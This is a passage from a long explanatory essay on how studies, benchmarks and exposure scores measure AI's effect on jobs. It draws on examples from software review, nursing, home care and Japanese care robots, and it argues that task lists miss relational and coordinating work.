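App marketplaces show the same gap as GitHub. The number of new apps clearly rose from mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

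Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

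where $C$ is the amount of code and $H$ the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent, because people still have to do the rest. The simple sum for the law firm misses this, since it adds up each task's saving as if the tasks didn't depend on one another.

Some of the remaining work also falls on different people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 a target of doubling the number of pull requests engineers merged within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it goes in.) By April 2026, active developers were submitting 44.3 a month each, up from 21.2. The main estimate, which removes the effects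 of company-wide changes, is that AI raised each developer's output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 percent, neither of them statistically clear.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI tools took over much of the reviewing. A trial that times only the person writing the code, as METR's did, would not measure these changes.

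He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later undid, so the company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained of larger and poorer pull requests whose submitters took too little responsibility for them, and reported that tired reviewers skimmed or skipped reviews.

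### Who gets the saved time

The best evidence on whether workers gain comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to administrative records of pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers. It compared the pay and hours of chatbot users with those of similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

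By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reports that users saved an average of 3 percent of their time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. If workers had received all of that saving as pay, the increase would have shown up in the estimates. The records stop before AI agents became common, so they can't show who has gained since. Comparing users with non-users also misses any change that affected both groups equally.

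About 85 percent of users said they spent some of the saved time on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or time off. Employers may have gained from the extra work, or customers from better service, but the study doesn't measure either.

AI also created new work, and 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of it. A pupil may save an hour of unpaid work on an essay while his teacher spends part of her evening working out who wrote it. Estimates of the time AI saves its users exclude the teacher's extra work.

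### Cost per successful task

OpenAI has proposed a measure that deals with part of this problem. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, suggests that companies judge AI by "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". They should ask whether AI completes work that matters, what each successful task costs, whether people can depend on the result, and whether each dollar buys more as usage grows. Only the cost comes with a sum:

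$$\text{cost per successful task} = \frac{\text{AI} + \text{staff time} + \text{review} + \text{retries} + \text{rework}}{\text{tasks that meet the required standard}}$$

Suppose the law firm uses AI to review 100 contracts. The model costs $1 per contract, the firm's lawyers spend $1,500 worth of time checking its work, and 80 of the reviews are good enough to use. Each usable review then costs $20. If a model that costs 10 cents per contract gets only 50 right and checking costs the same, each usable review costs just over $30. The cheaper model therefore costs more per usable review, and this conclusion commercially benefits a company whose best models cost the most.

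Measures that include the cost of AI are better than those that only count hours saved. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The sum still includes only what the firm pays for. If a customer spends 40 minutes getting a chatbot to understand her problem, her time costs the company nothing. Friar wants the cost compared with the value of the result but offers no way to calculate that value. Each company also decides how high to set the standard for "done".

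### When the time is what matters

All these measures count less time spent as a gain, which is reasonable for drafting contracts. But suppose a man who usually spends three hours a day with his dying mother now leaves after 20 minutes because an AI companion keeps her company. The formula gives a time saving of 89 percent. Yet his company was itself what he gave her, and probably what she wanted, rather than a means of producing something else. Statisticians who price household hours at a wage face a similar difficulty, and so does a hospice that pays a nurse to sit with patients.

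Many care tasks are worth speeding up. A man who looks after his mother would be glad to spend less time on hold to a pharmacy, and she would lose nothing. He may not want shorter visits with her, so an analyst could count savings on the phone calls and enter zero for the visits. That gives the right total, but it makes the visits look like a part of life that technology has failed to improve. Anthropic does something similar when it lists running school clubs among the parts of a teacher's job that AI doesn't speed up, and describes such tasks as potential bottlenecks. A teacher who enjoys running the chess club may not want to spend less time on it.

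Supporters of AI at work reasonably reply that time saved on paperwork can be spent on people. Medicine is a fair test of this, because doctors spend much of their day writing notes and AI tools can now listen to a consultation and draft the note. In one of the best trials, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to one of two such tools or to their usual way of working. Doctors using one tool spent about 10 percent less time writing notes than the comparison group, and the other tool made no clear difference.

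If a note takes five minutes, a 10 percent saving is half a minute per patient, or ten minutes over a day with 20 patients. This saving is useful but far smaller than the 80 percent in Anthropic's estimates. A record of time spent on notes also can't show how the ten minutes were used. The doctor might talk longer with a frightened patient or get home earlier, or her clinic might book another appointment. The extra appointment would help someone who would otherwise have waited, but it wouldn't give the frightened patient any more of her attention. To test the reply properly, a trial would have to measure the time doctors spend with each patient as well as on notes.

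Even that would miss one possible benefit. A doctor who doesn't have to type can look at her patient while he talks, which may make the consultation better even if it still takes ten minutes and AI saves no time.

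## Task databases: how a job becomes a list of scorable parts

Priced benchmarks and estimates of hours saved both begin with a list of tasks, usually the one in O\*NET. Turning a job into a test score takes several more steps, and each step leaves out some of the work.

Suppose a hospital nurse starts her shift and finds that a man recovering from surgery, who chatted with her all afternoon the day before, now answers in single words. His temperature and blood pressure are normal. She checks on him again after twenty minutes, persuades a busy doctor to examine him, asks a colleague to give her other patients their medicines, and writes a note. The next morning she goes to see how he is.

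### From a shift to a score

O\*NET describes nursing in general statements. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of acute care nurses setting up, operating or monitoring equipment such as ventilators, catheters and central lines. Other statements cover recording symptoms and coordinating with the rest of the medical team. But a statement about patients in general can't include a nurse's continuity with one patient, such as when she notices a change in a man because she knows how he talked the day before.

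Workers then rate each task for relevance, importance and frequency. They don't report how long it takes, so researchers who need hours have to infer them. GDPval divides each rating by its maximum and averages the three to get a weight for the task, so no task can weigh more than 1, however much depends on it. Suppose nurses rate recording vital signs 7 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 100 out of 100 for relevance, and rate responding to a sudden collapse 2, 5 and 100. The weights come to 0.93 and 0.76, so recording vital signs counts for more than an emergency response that can save a life.

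Patwardhan and colleagues found 36 occupations with no ratings to average in the O\*NET releases they used, including software developers and paramedics. For most of these occupations, they counted how often each task appeared in the list, which usually gave every task the same weight.

GPT-4o next labels each task as digital or non-digital. The labels don't include one for tasks done partly at the bedside and partly at a computer, so a task such as recording symptoms can count in full towards the job's digital share, even though the benchmark can test only the writing.

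A professional then turns some of the digital work into a written request, often with files. A GDPval reviewer must confirm that someone else in the occupation could do the task with the context provided. This is a fair rule for a test, but it excludes anything a nurse knows only from looking after a patient for three days. The test also leaves out noticing that something needs doing, which was the hardest part of the nurse's morning, because whoever wrote the request has already done it.

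The public set has 220 tasks, five for each occupation. They touch 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the researchers counted (14 percent) and 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities (63 percent), so the benchmark looks more complete when work is divided into broader categories.

Each task requires a finished product. The nurse's note would qualify, but persuading the doctor and rearranging the medicines would produce nothing she could hand in. Most of the coordination is therefore left out at this step, although O\*NET listed it.

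Finally, when a grader compares the model's note with a professional's, neither writer has to answer for what happens to the patient. On a real ward, the nurse sees the next morning whether the patient is better or worse, and she may have to explain her decisions to his family.

A list of test tasks also leaves out part of a school social worker's job. It can include writing her report on a pupil, but not the two years it took him to trust her enough to talk about home.

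### Exposure scores, then and now

Exposure scores stop earlier in this process. Researchers rate the task statements themselves, without asking any AI system to do the work. The best-known scores are those of Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They asked whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task belonged to class E1 if the model alone could do this, to E2 if it would take additional software built on the model, and to E0 otherwise. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of a job's tasks in those classes, its exposure has three versions:

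$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

If a nurse's job had 20 equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and eight E2, her exposure would be 10 percent on the narrowest version, 30 percent on $\beta$ and 50 percent on the broadest. The widely quoted results use $\beta$. About 80 percent of US workers were in jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in jobs with at least half exposed. Based on the human raters' labels, the share of workers in jobs with at least half their tasks exposed was 3 percent on the narrowest version and 49 percent on the broadest.

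"Equivalent quality" meant that the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. In principle, this keeps relational work from being rated as exposed, since many patients would care. But the human raters were familiar with language models but weren't nurses, and they mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. Human and GPT-4 raters tended to have trouble rating meetings, negotiations and counselling. The researchers acknowledged that a job may not divide entirely into tasks, in which case, they wrote, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

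The 2023 scores describe an early stage of the technology, but other researchers and policymakers kept using them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces their spread and describes attempts to replace them. In one attempt, Yin and others applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models' scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine thinking with physical work, such as nursing.

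In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. They gave the models recent news and research, along with O\*NET's survey data on how much each occupation involves face-to-face discussion and responsibility for other people's safety. Each model had to divide a task into smaller parts and base its rating on the part that took up most of the time. The researchers then adjusted the combined ratings to fit records of how people use Claude.

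The biggest difference from the 2023 scores came from the half credit for software that nobody had built yet. The table shows how many US workers have an exposure above 0.5 when that credit changes:

| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The new ratings give a higher count of exposed workers than the old ones with no credit, and a lower count with half or full credit. Mouchel and colleagues say no data can settle how much credit is right.

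The exposure score of general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, which seems closer to what happens when a doctor examines a child. But the new method changed several things at once, so the extra information about the job may not explain the fall. The rule about the longest part can also hide real uses of AI. Nearly a quarter of the tasks for which people were observably using Claude were rated as having no exposure. Most of these tasks involved some drafting, like the nurse's note, but were mainly other work.

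Usage data don't provide an independent check on the 2023 ratings, because Anthropic's measure of observed use counts only tasks classed as feasible in those ratings. If GPT-4 rated a nursing task in 2023 as one a language model couldn't help with, the measure stays at zero for that task however many nurses now use Claude for it.

Other researchers have tried to include responsibility in the score. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an index that combines ratings of AI capability and business risk. If the risk is high enough, the work counts as unsuitable for automation however capable the models are. This is a sensible addition, although the risk to the business can differ from the risk to the patient.

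### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend. The nurse may have had this kind of tacit knowledge, being sure that something was wrong before she could say what it was. A survey that asks nurses to rate written statements is a poor way to find out how she knew.

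The economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had changed. Programmers had to write down every rule a computer followed. They could do this for much of bookkeeping, so computers took over that work. Most of what people do when they clean a cluttered room or calm an angry customer is hard to write down as rules, so people went on doing both, although one pays far less than the other. The explanation covers only what programmers could specify, not how difficult or valuable the work is.

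Modern AI systems weaken this argument because they learn from examples instead of following written rules. A model can learn to recognise a face, or to write in the tone that lawyers expect, without anyone explaining how. Autor himself recognised that machine learning might get around the problem, so tacit knowledge is not necessarily a permanent limit on AI.

However, a model can learn only from examples in a form it can use. The hospital's records contain the man's normal temperature but not the way he spoke on two successive afternoons. Microphones and cameras on the ward could capture that if patients agreed to be recorded, and a model trained on the recordings might become better than nurses at spotting patients who are about to deteriorate. Until somebody tests such a system, a high score on written tasks is weak evidence that a model has this knowledge, but nobody can conclude that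 the model lacks it just because the test leaves it out.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) has AI models rate O\*NET tasks on four criteria, one of which is tacit knowledge. This is better than leaving it out, but the models have to estimate from a short task statement how much of the work depends on knowledge people can't put into words.

### Invisible coordinating work

When the nurse asked her colleague to take over the medicines, she was doing articulation work. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, a 1999 paper by the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, uses the term for fitting people's tasks together and getting things back on track when something unexpected happens. People rarely notice this work when it goes well. If the medicines arrive on time, the ward's records show that they did, but not the conversation that made it possible.

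Star and Strauss argued that no work is invisible in itself, because what people see depends on the indicators they use. One remedy is to add the missing work to the list. They discussed nurses who tried this by writing a detailed classification of nursing, so that hospitals would recognise what they did. But managers can also monitor and cut work once it has a name and a number. A nurse who has to log each conversation with a colleague may have fewer such conversations.

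Links between tasks can delay automation, as they did at AT&T. The company had machines that could connect telephone calls long before it stopped using operators for this seemingly narrow, repetitive task. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that switching calls interacted with nearly every other activity in the company. Automation began only after AT&T had adapted both itself and the technology to work together. A score for connecting calls would therefore have been a poor guide to when the operators would lose their jobs.

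### What a full prompt supplies

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much a detailed request helps a model. They rewrote GDPval's prompts to leave out where to find data in the files, how to approach the task and the detailed formatting requirements. The new prompts averaged 42 percent of the original length. Human experts graded GPT-5's work and found it worse with the shorter prompts than with the full ones. The model struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

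This is direct evidence that whoever writes a GDPval prompt has already done part of the professional's job. The experiment tested only one model, now well out of date, on an early version of the public tasks, and it removed three kinds of help at once. Formatting errors were the main reason GPT-5 lost comparisons even with full prompts, so some of the decline may have come from badly laid-out documents rather than from failing to see what mattered. The short prompts also still told the model that there was something to do, whereas the nurse had to work without being told.

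Newer tests give the model less help. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) has 130 healthcare and finance tasks written to resemble a quick message from a colleague. The healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, some of them irrelevant. GDPval's public prompts average 337 words and usually come with one file or none. Even cut to 42 percent of their length, they would still average about 140 words, nearly three times as many as the DAYJOB healthcare requests.

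In one task, an urgent-care clinician wants a quick look at laboratory results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless weakness of the face. The patient's file also mentions neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery and a possible stroke. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the diagnosis and called discharge reasonable. A version of xAI's Grok linked these symptoms to a possible arterial tear and recommended emergency tests.

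An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion on a long list. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rates, at 24.7 percent in healthcare and 23.9 percent in finance. This standard is strict, and Finley and colleagues don't report how often a professional would meet it. When they accepted work that met 90 percent of the criteria, the same model's healthcare score rose to 62.4 percent, but work could then pass despite an error that would kill the patient. Anthropic developed both Claude Opus 5.5 and the AI model that judged the work, so small differences between developers' scores warrant some caution.

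DAYJOB shows that researchers can test whether a model questions a request, and that the best models of late 2026 don't reliably do so. The model has to find much of the context that GDPval's prompts supply in advance. But in the stroke case, somebody had already heard the slurred speech and written it down. Reviewers also check that the files contain enough to solve each task, and the model can't ask anyone a question. A system could therefore pass every task and still be unable to spot the quiet man on the ward if nobody had recorded his symptoms.

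### When tasks depend on one another

Suppose a nurse's job has ten tasks and an AI system can do nine of them. A simple count scores the system at 90 percent. But if those nine are paperwork tasks that take four hours of a twelve-hour shift, the system does only a third of the work by time. Weighting tasks by time would correct this, but weights can't capture cases where the value of each task depends on how well somebody does the others.

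Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study this problem with a model in which output is a product of task qualities. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although nearly everything else on board worked. In a simple version with ten tasks,

$$Y = V \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_{10}$$

where $V$ is the value of the job done perfectly and each $q$ is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1.

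Let $V$ be $1,000 a day. A nurse who does all ten tasks at a quality of 0.9 produces $349, because the quality scores multiply. If an AI system does nine of the tasks at 0.99 and she continues to do the tenth at 0.9, output rises to $822. If the time she saves lets her raise the quality of the tenth task to 0.98, output reaches $895. But if the hospital dismisses her because AI does 90 percent of her tasks, and nobody does the tenth, output is zero.

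In this example no task has a fixed share of the value, because leaving out any of the ten loses all of it. The AI system also makes the nurse's remaining task more valuable. Raising that task's quality from 0.9 to 0.98 would have added $31 a day before the system arrived, and now it adds $73. Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' total pay can therefore rise when firms automate part of a job. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure indices that add up task scores will overstate how many workers lose their jobs.

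A pure product is an extreme assumption, since a nurse who forgets one form hasn't made the rest of her care worthless. Many jobs also include tasks that workers could drop without much harm. Most work probably lies between a sum and a product. An exposure score doesn't show where, so two jobs with the same score could respond to AI in opposite ways.

The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps as a single chain. Suppose discharging a patient takes a nurse six steps of ten minutes each, AI can do three of them, and checking its work takes four minutes each time. If the three steps are consecutive, the nurse checks once and saves 26 minutes. If they alternate with steps she has to do herself, she checks three times and saves only 18 minutes. An exposure score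 would be 50 percent in both cases.

Which tasks remain also matters. *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) defines expertise as the specialised knowledge or competence needed to achieve a particular goal. Expertise has market value only if it is scarce and people value the goal. Autor and the economist Neil Thompson argue that automation affects pay differently depending on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. If AI takes over a nurse's routine charting, the remaining work needs more expertise and fewer people can do it, so her pay may rise even if hospitals hire fewer nurses. If AI takes over the difficult judgements and leaves her to carry out instructions, more people can do the job and her pay may fall.

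Lund and colleagues describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. Automation predicted job losses and stagnant wages only where it lowered the expertise a job required. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) found that employers asked for more detailed skills in job advertisements after automating some of their work. These skills strongly affect pay, but economists usually can't observe them. The work that remains after automation may therefore be the part that a task list describes least well.

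Some of it may not appear in payroll records either. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans considers workers who spend unpaid time on parts of their job they enjoy. A nurse might stay after her shift to talk to a lonely patient. Her employer can require a minimum amount of a task but can't stop her from doing more, and Gans argues that this gives firms another reason to automate the tasks workers like best. A wage bill would not include the nurse's extra time or the loss if a machine took over the conversation.

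### Why researchers still need lists

Anyone who measures a job has to divide it up somehow, and lists of tasks work better than the whole-occupation labels they replaced. A well-known estimate from 2013, which labelled whole occupations, put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), estimates for OECD countries fell to between 9 and 14 percent once Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn took account of the different tasks within each occupation. A list also helps a hospital decide where to try an AI tool first, because it separates tasks such as writing discharge letters and planning rotas.

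This is a good argument for listing tasks, but not for adding up the scores as if the list were the whole job. A hospital that wants to know how an AI tool affects nursing could introduce it on some wards and not others, then compare infections, deaths, complaints and how many nurses leave. It wouldn't need a complete list of what nurses do. If the tool left nurses less time with patients, and they missed more people like the quiet man, the comparison might show it. Such a trial would take far longer than grading 220 documents, and the developer might replace the model before the results were ready.

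## Field studies: relational and embodied work in practice

A hospital trial might show that patients do worse when nurses have less time with them, but not what the nurses had been doing in the lost time. To find that out, researchers have to watch people work and ask them about it. Sociologists and anthropologists have done this in clinics, schools and nursing homes. Much of what they describe is relational work, whose result depends on the relationship between the worker and the person served, or embodied work, which requires a body to be present.

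### Emotional and connective labour

For *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild studied flight attendants, whose airline wanted them to be warm to passengers, and bill collectors, whose employers wanted them to be harsh to debtors. Both had to manage their own feelings to produce a feeling in somebody else. Hochschild called this emotional labour when people did it for a wage, as a flight attendant does when staying patient with a rude passenger. A father may also manage his feelings to stay patient with his toddler, but he isn't paid for it.

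Allison Pugh, also a sociologist, builds on Hochschild's idea in *The Last Human Job* (2024). She uses "connective labour" for the work of understanding another person in a way that makes them feel "seen". A worker listens for the other person's point of view, controls her own reactions so that he will keep talking, and shows him what she has understood. He also has to take part, since he can reject her account of him.

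According to *The Irreducible Link*, Thomé's (2025) review of the book, Pugh studied this through about 100 interviews, mostly with therapists, doctors and teachers, but also with some of the people they served and with designers of AI systems. She also spent 300 hours observing clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory.

One doctor told Pugh that when he asks patients about stress, some of them break down in tears. He then learns what is really wrong, which often matters much more than the minor muscle pain they came about. The connection helps him diagnose patients, but Pugh argues that it also has value in itself, because it gives both people dignity and makes the work worth doing. A study that measured only the patients' health would miss that value.

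The same doctor complained that each visit created a long list of items to enter in the electronic record. In an interview with the Association of American Medical Colleges, Pugh says many doctors were proud of having learned to type while looking a patient in the eye, but she regards the need to do so as an obstacle. Record-keeping takes time away from patient care, and a script of questions can steer the doctor away from whatever the patient came to say.

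Some systems helped, however. A teacher in a poor district asked her pupils each morning to rate their mood by holding up zero to five fingers. One girl said she felt depressed, and the teacher talked to her and discovered that she had been cutting herself. The finger count is a crude measure, but it was useful because the teacher had time to follow it up. By contrast, a coach at an online programme for social anxiety had scripted messages to send, but her clients wanted to talk, and some talked to her every week for months. She quit after her employer raised her load from seven clients a day to twelve.

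These interviews are good evidence of what such workers do and what hinders them. They can't show how much connection improves health or learning, and people who find their work meaningful may be more willing to discuss it. Thomé notes that salespeople and politicians can use the same skills for selfish ends, a point Pugh mentions only briefly.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Pugh concludes that connective labour can't be standardised or digitised, and that replacing the people who do it with AI would harm those they serve. Her conclusion combines the claims that nobody can score relational work, that AI can't do it, and that its value depends on a human doing it. The last claim can be true even when the first two are false. For example, software can write a good birthday card and a judge can score it, but a child may still want one that her grandfather wrote.

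Researchers can ask a patient whether he felt understood, and psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure the bond between therapists and their clients. The claim about scoring is therefore false if it means that no measurement is possible. Pugh's evidence supports the weaker claim that scoring this work can damage it if the worker has to stop and collect the data.

Her interviews provide much less evidence about what AI can do. Testing that would require comparing AI's results with people's. To test whether a service's value depends on a human providing it, a researcher would also have to keep the service the same and change only who the recipient thinks provided it.

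Pugh identifies three arguments for using AI in these jobs. The first is that AI is better than nothing where staff are scarce, the second is that it is better than humans because it doesn't judge, and the third is that AI and humans are better together. The "better than nothing" argument depends on how little human attention people get now. Pugh expects poorer people to get AI first while the rich continue to see professionals in person.

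### Home care by the minute

Home care workers visit older and disabled people to help them wash, dress and use the toilet. In the UK, the state funds about 80 percent of this care, and local councils buy most of it from private companies. Many councils have required the companies to log when each visit starts and ends, and have paid only for the minutes logged.

*Care in a time of austerity*, a study by Hayes and Moore, draws on interviews with 14 women in south-west England who worked under this system. Most companies passed the rule on to their staff, so a worker's real pay was

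$$\text{pay per working hour} = \text{hourly rate} \times \frac{\text{logged time}}{\text{total working time}}$$

One worker, Shelley, wore her uniform for 15 hours a day and was paid for five to eight of them. At a hypothetical rate of £10 an hour, six paid hours would give her £4 for each hour in uniform. The women typically estimated that they were paid for about half their working time.

Travel accounted for only part of the difference. If a worker reached a half-hour visit 15 minutes late, she could log only the remaining 15 minutes, even if the client's care took the full half hour. Another worker, Rita, said she could earn less on days with more visits, because she could lose paid minutes at each one. She might have to wait for a colleague to help hoist a heavy client, or for a relative to get off the phone she needed to log in. A third worker stayed for several hours without pay when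 a stairlift broke down with a client on it.

Conversation became unpaid too. *Electronic monitoring of homecare* (2022), a set of slides, quotes a manager who told staff that the council wouldn't pay them to stay for a chat, but that they could log out and chat in their own time. The worker and her client might have the same conversation as before, but it would no longer appear in her paid hours. Anyone who used payroll records to measure home care would miss it, along with the hours beside the stairlift.

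Hampshire saved more than £1 million in 2013/14, and two other councils reported saving a tenth of what they spent on buying adult social care. The councils also had a legitimate reason to keep records, since they wanted to know that the companies' staff had made the visits.

Fourteen workers recruited through social media and local networks may not be typical. Hayes and Moore also cite Brown and Korczynski's earlier study of a pilot scheme among public-sector workers whose pay didn't depend on the log. Monitoring intensified their work but didn't reduce how much they did beyond what was required. This suggests that paying by the logged minute did more harm than the logging itself.

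Larger surveys confirm that the pay rule is common. *It's All About Time*, by Rubery and colleagues, found that limiting pay to time with clients was widespread among 52 English providers. In Homecare Voices' *Behind Closed Doors*, a 2026 survey of 511 current and former workers, 72 percent said they were paid only for contact time. To keep people in the job, 70 percent wanted pay for all their working time and 55 percent wanted a higher basic rate. Most or all of the people they visited were regularly lonely, according to 81 percent.

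Homecare Voices campaigns for workers, so its respondents may be unusually dissatisfied. But Cooney (2026) reports in *Homecare Association responds to Homecare Voices report Behind Closed Doors* that the employers' association largely accepts its account of insecure hours and unpaid travel. The Homecare Association (2026) says care in England should cost at least £34.42 an hour, while the average fee paid is about £24. A company that receives 30 percent less than this minimum will find it hard to pay workers for time spent in conversation, even if its managers value it.

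There is less evidence on continuity. One woman in Hayes and Moore's study lost many of her regular visits when her employer took on new staff and shared out the hours. Her clients then had to get used to someone new, but the researchers didn't measure how this affected them. None of these surveys record how much workers and clients talked before and after monitoring began.

In the United States, federal law requires states to use electronic visit verification for home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The system records the service, client, caregiver, date, location, and start and end times. Generations' *We Didn't Mean to Design Conversation Out of Home Care*, a commentary, not a study, accepts that the system confirms visits well. It argues that these records have become the standard account of home care but don't record whether a visit did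 the client any good beyond the tasks completed.

Pugh argues in an essay for CLOSLER that standardised work of this kind is easier to automate. She met engineers who were designing AI nurses to admit and discharge patients. The danger in home care, for example, is that if a visit has been reduced to washing, dressing and medicines, a machine that could do those three things would seem to do the whole job.

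### One Japanese nursing home and 857 others

The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with the engineers who ran a large Japanese care-robot project, then seven months at a nursing home he calls Sakura, where staff tested three robots for six weeks each. Hug lifted residents, Paro was a furry robot seal that responded to touch, and Pepper was a humanoid that led recreation sessions.

The care workers rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. Wright had expected them to welcome it because more than 80 percent of them reported back pain. In *Relatives and Robots*, an AAGE interview, Wright explains that they wanted to care with their own hands, and that one thought the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". For these workers, lifting was also a way of being close to someone, but the engineers had treated it as moving a body from one place to another,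 an approach Wright calls "algorithmic care".

The robots also added work, because staff had to spend time away from residents to clean, store, update and move them. According to Allison's review of Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the home's director decided that none of the three robots had saved enough time. The workers were not hostile to technology in general. They already kept their notes on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

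Residents were less opposed to the robots than staff were: some didn't mind them, and some were fond of Paro. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, suggests that Paro may have done better than the care team and Wright himself indicated. This matters for the claim that care is worth more from a human, because the claim's strongest supporters in this home were the workers, who had their own reasons to protect the part of the job they liked.

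Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, used a very different method. They analysed survey data from 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, of which 26 percent had at least one robot. A simple comparison could mislead, since a well-run home might be better both at buying robots and at keeping staff. The researchers therefore used the fact that some regional governments planned to subsidise more robots than others. If those plans had no other connection with staffing, then in simplified form

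$$\text{effect of having robots} = \frac{\text{difference in staffing}}{\text{difference in share of homes with robots}}$$

where both differences are between regions with generous and less generous plans. Suppose homes in generous regions have 3 percent more staff and are 10 percentage points more likely to have robots. The estimated effect of having robots is then 30 percent.

By this method, homes with robots employed 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses, and their managers were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All of the growth was among "non-regular" employees, who are often part-time and have fewer benefits. The number of regular employees did not clearly change. An earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), also reported lower monthly wages for regular nurses.

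The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The simple comparison found a staffing difference of only 3 to 8 percent, and dividing by a small number magnifies errors. In the invented example, if something other than robots caused one of the 3 percentage points, the estimate would fall from 30 to 20 percent. The survey also didn't record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two half-time workers would appear to have added staff, though its residents would get no more care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that total staff time may not have changed.

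Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed nursing homes from 2020 to 2022. As homes adopted robots, staff spent more of their effort on "human touch" tasks, and homes used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. These are correlations, so better management could explain some of them. According to a Cato Institute summary, robots meant to help residents move about were also associated with more falls.

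Wright's findings and the survey results conflict less than they seem to. Wright watched staff try three unfamiliar machines, two of which were designed to interact with residents. In the 2017 survey, the most common robots were monitors that alert staff when someone has fallen or got out of bed, and only 2.8 percent of homes had a robot for communication. A worker may be glad to have a sensor monitor a corridor at night and still want to lift a resident herself. Wright's trial also lasted only six weeks, so staff had all the trouble of learning the machines and may have seen little of the benefit.

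Eggleston and Wright do disagree about lifting. When Eggleston's team surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, 87.6 percent agreed that non-wearable lifting robots reduce the physical burden on workers. But managers don't do most of the lifting, and the workers Wright studied had never denied that Hug could spare their backs. They objected to what it did to the resident.

None of these robots replaced a care worker. They were far less capable than current AI systems, so their failures at Sakura are weak evidence about what later machines will be able to do.

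### When people prefer the machine's reply

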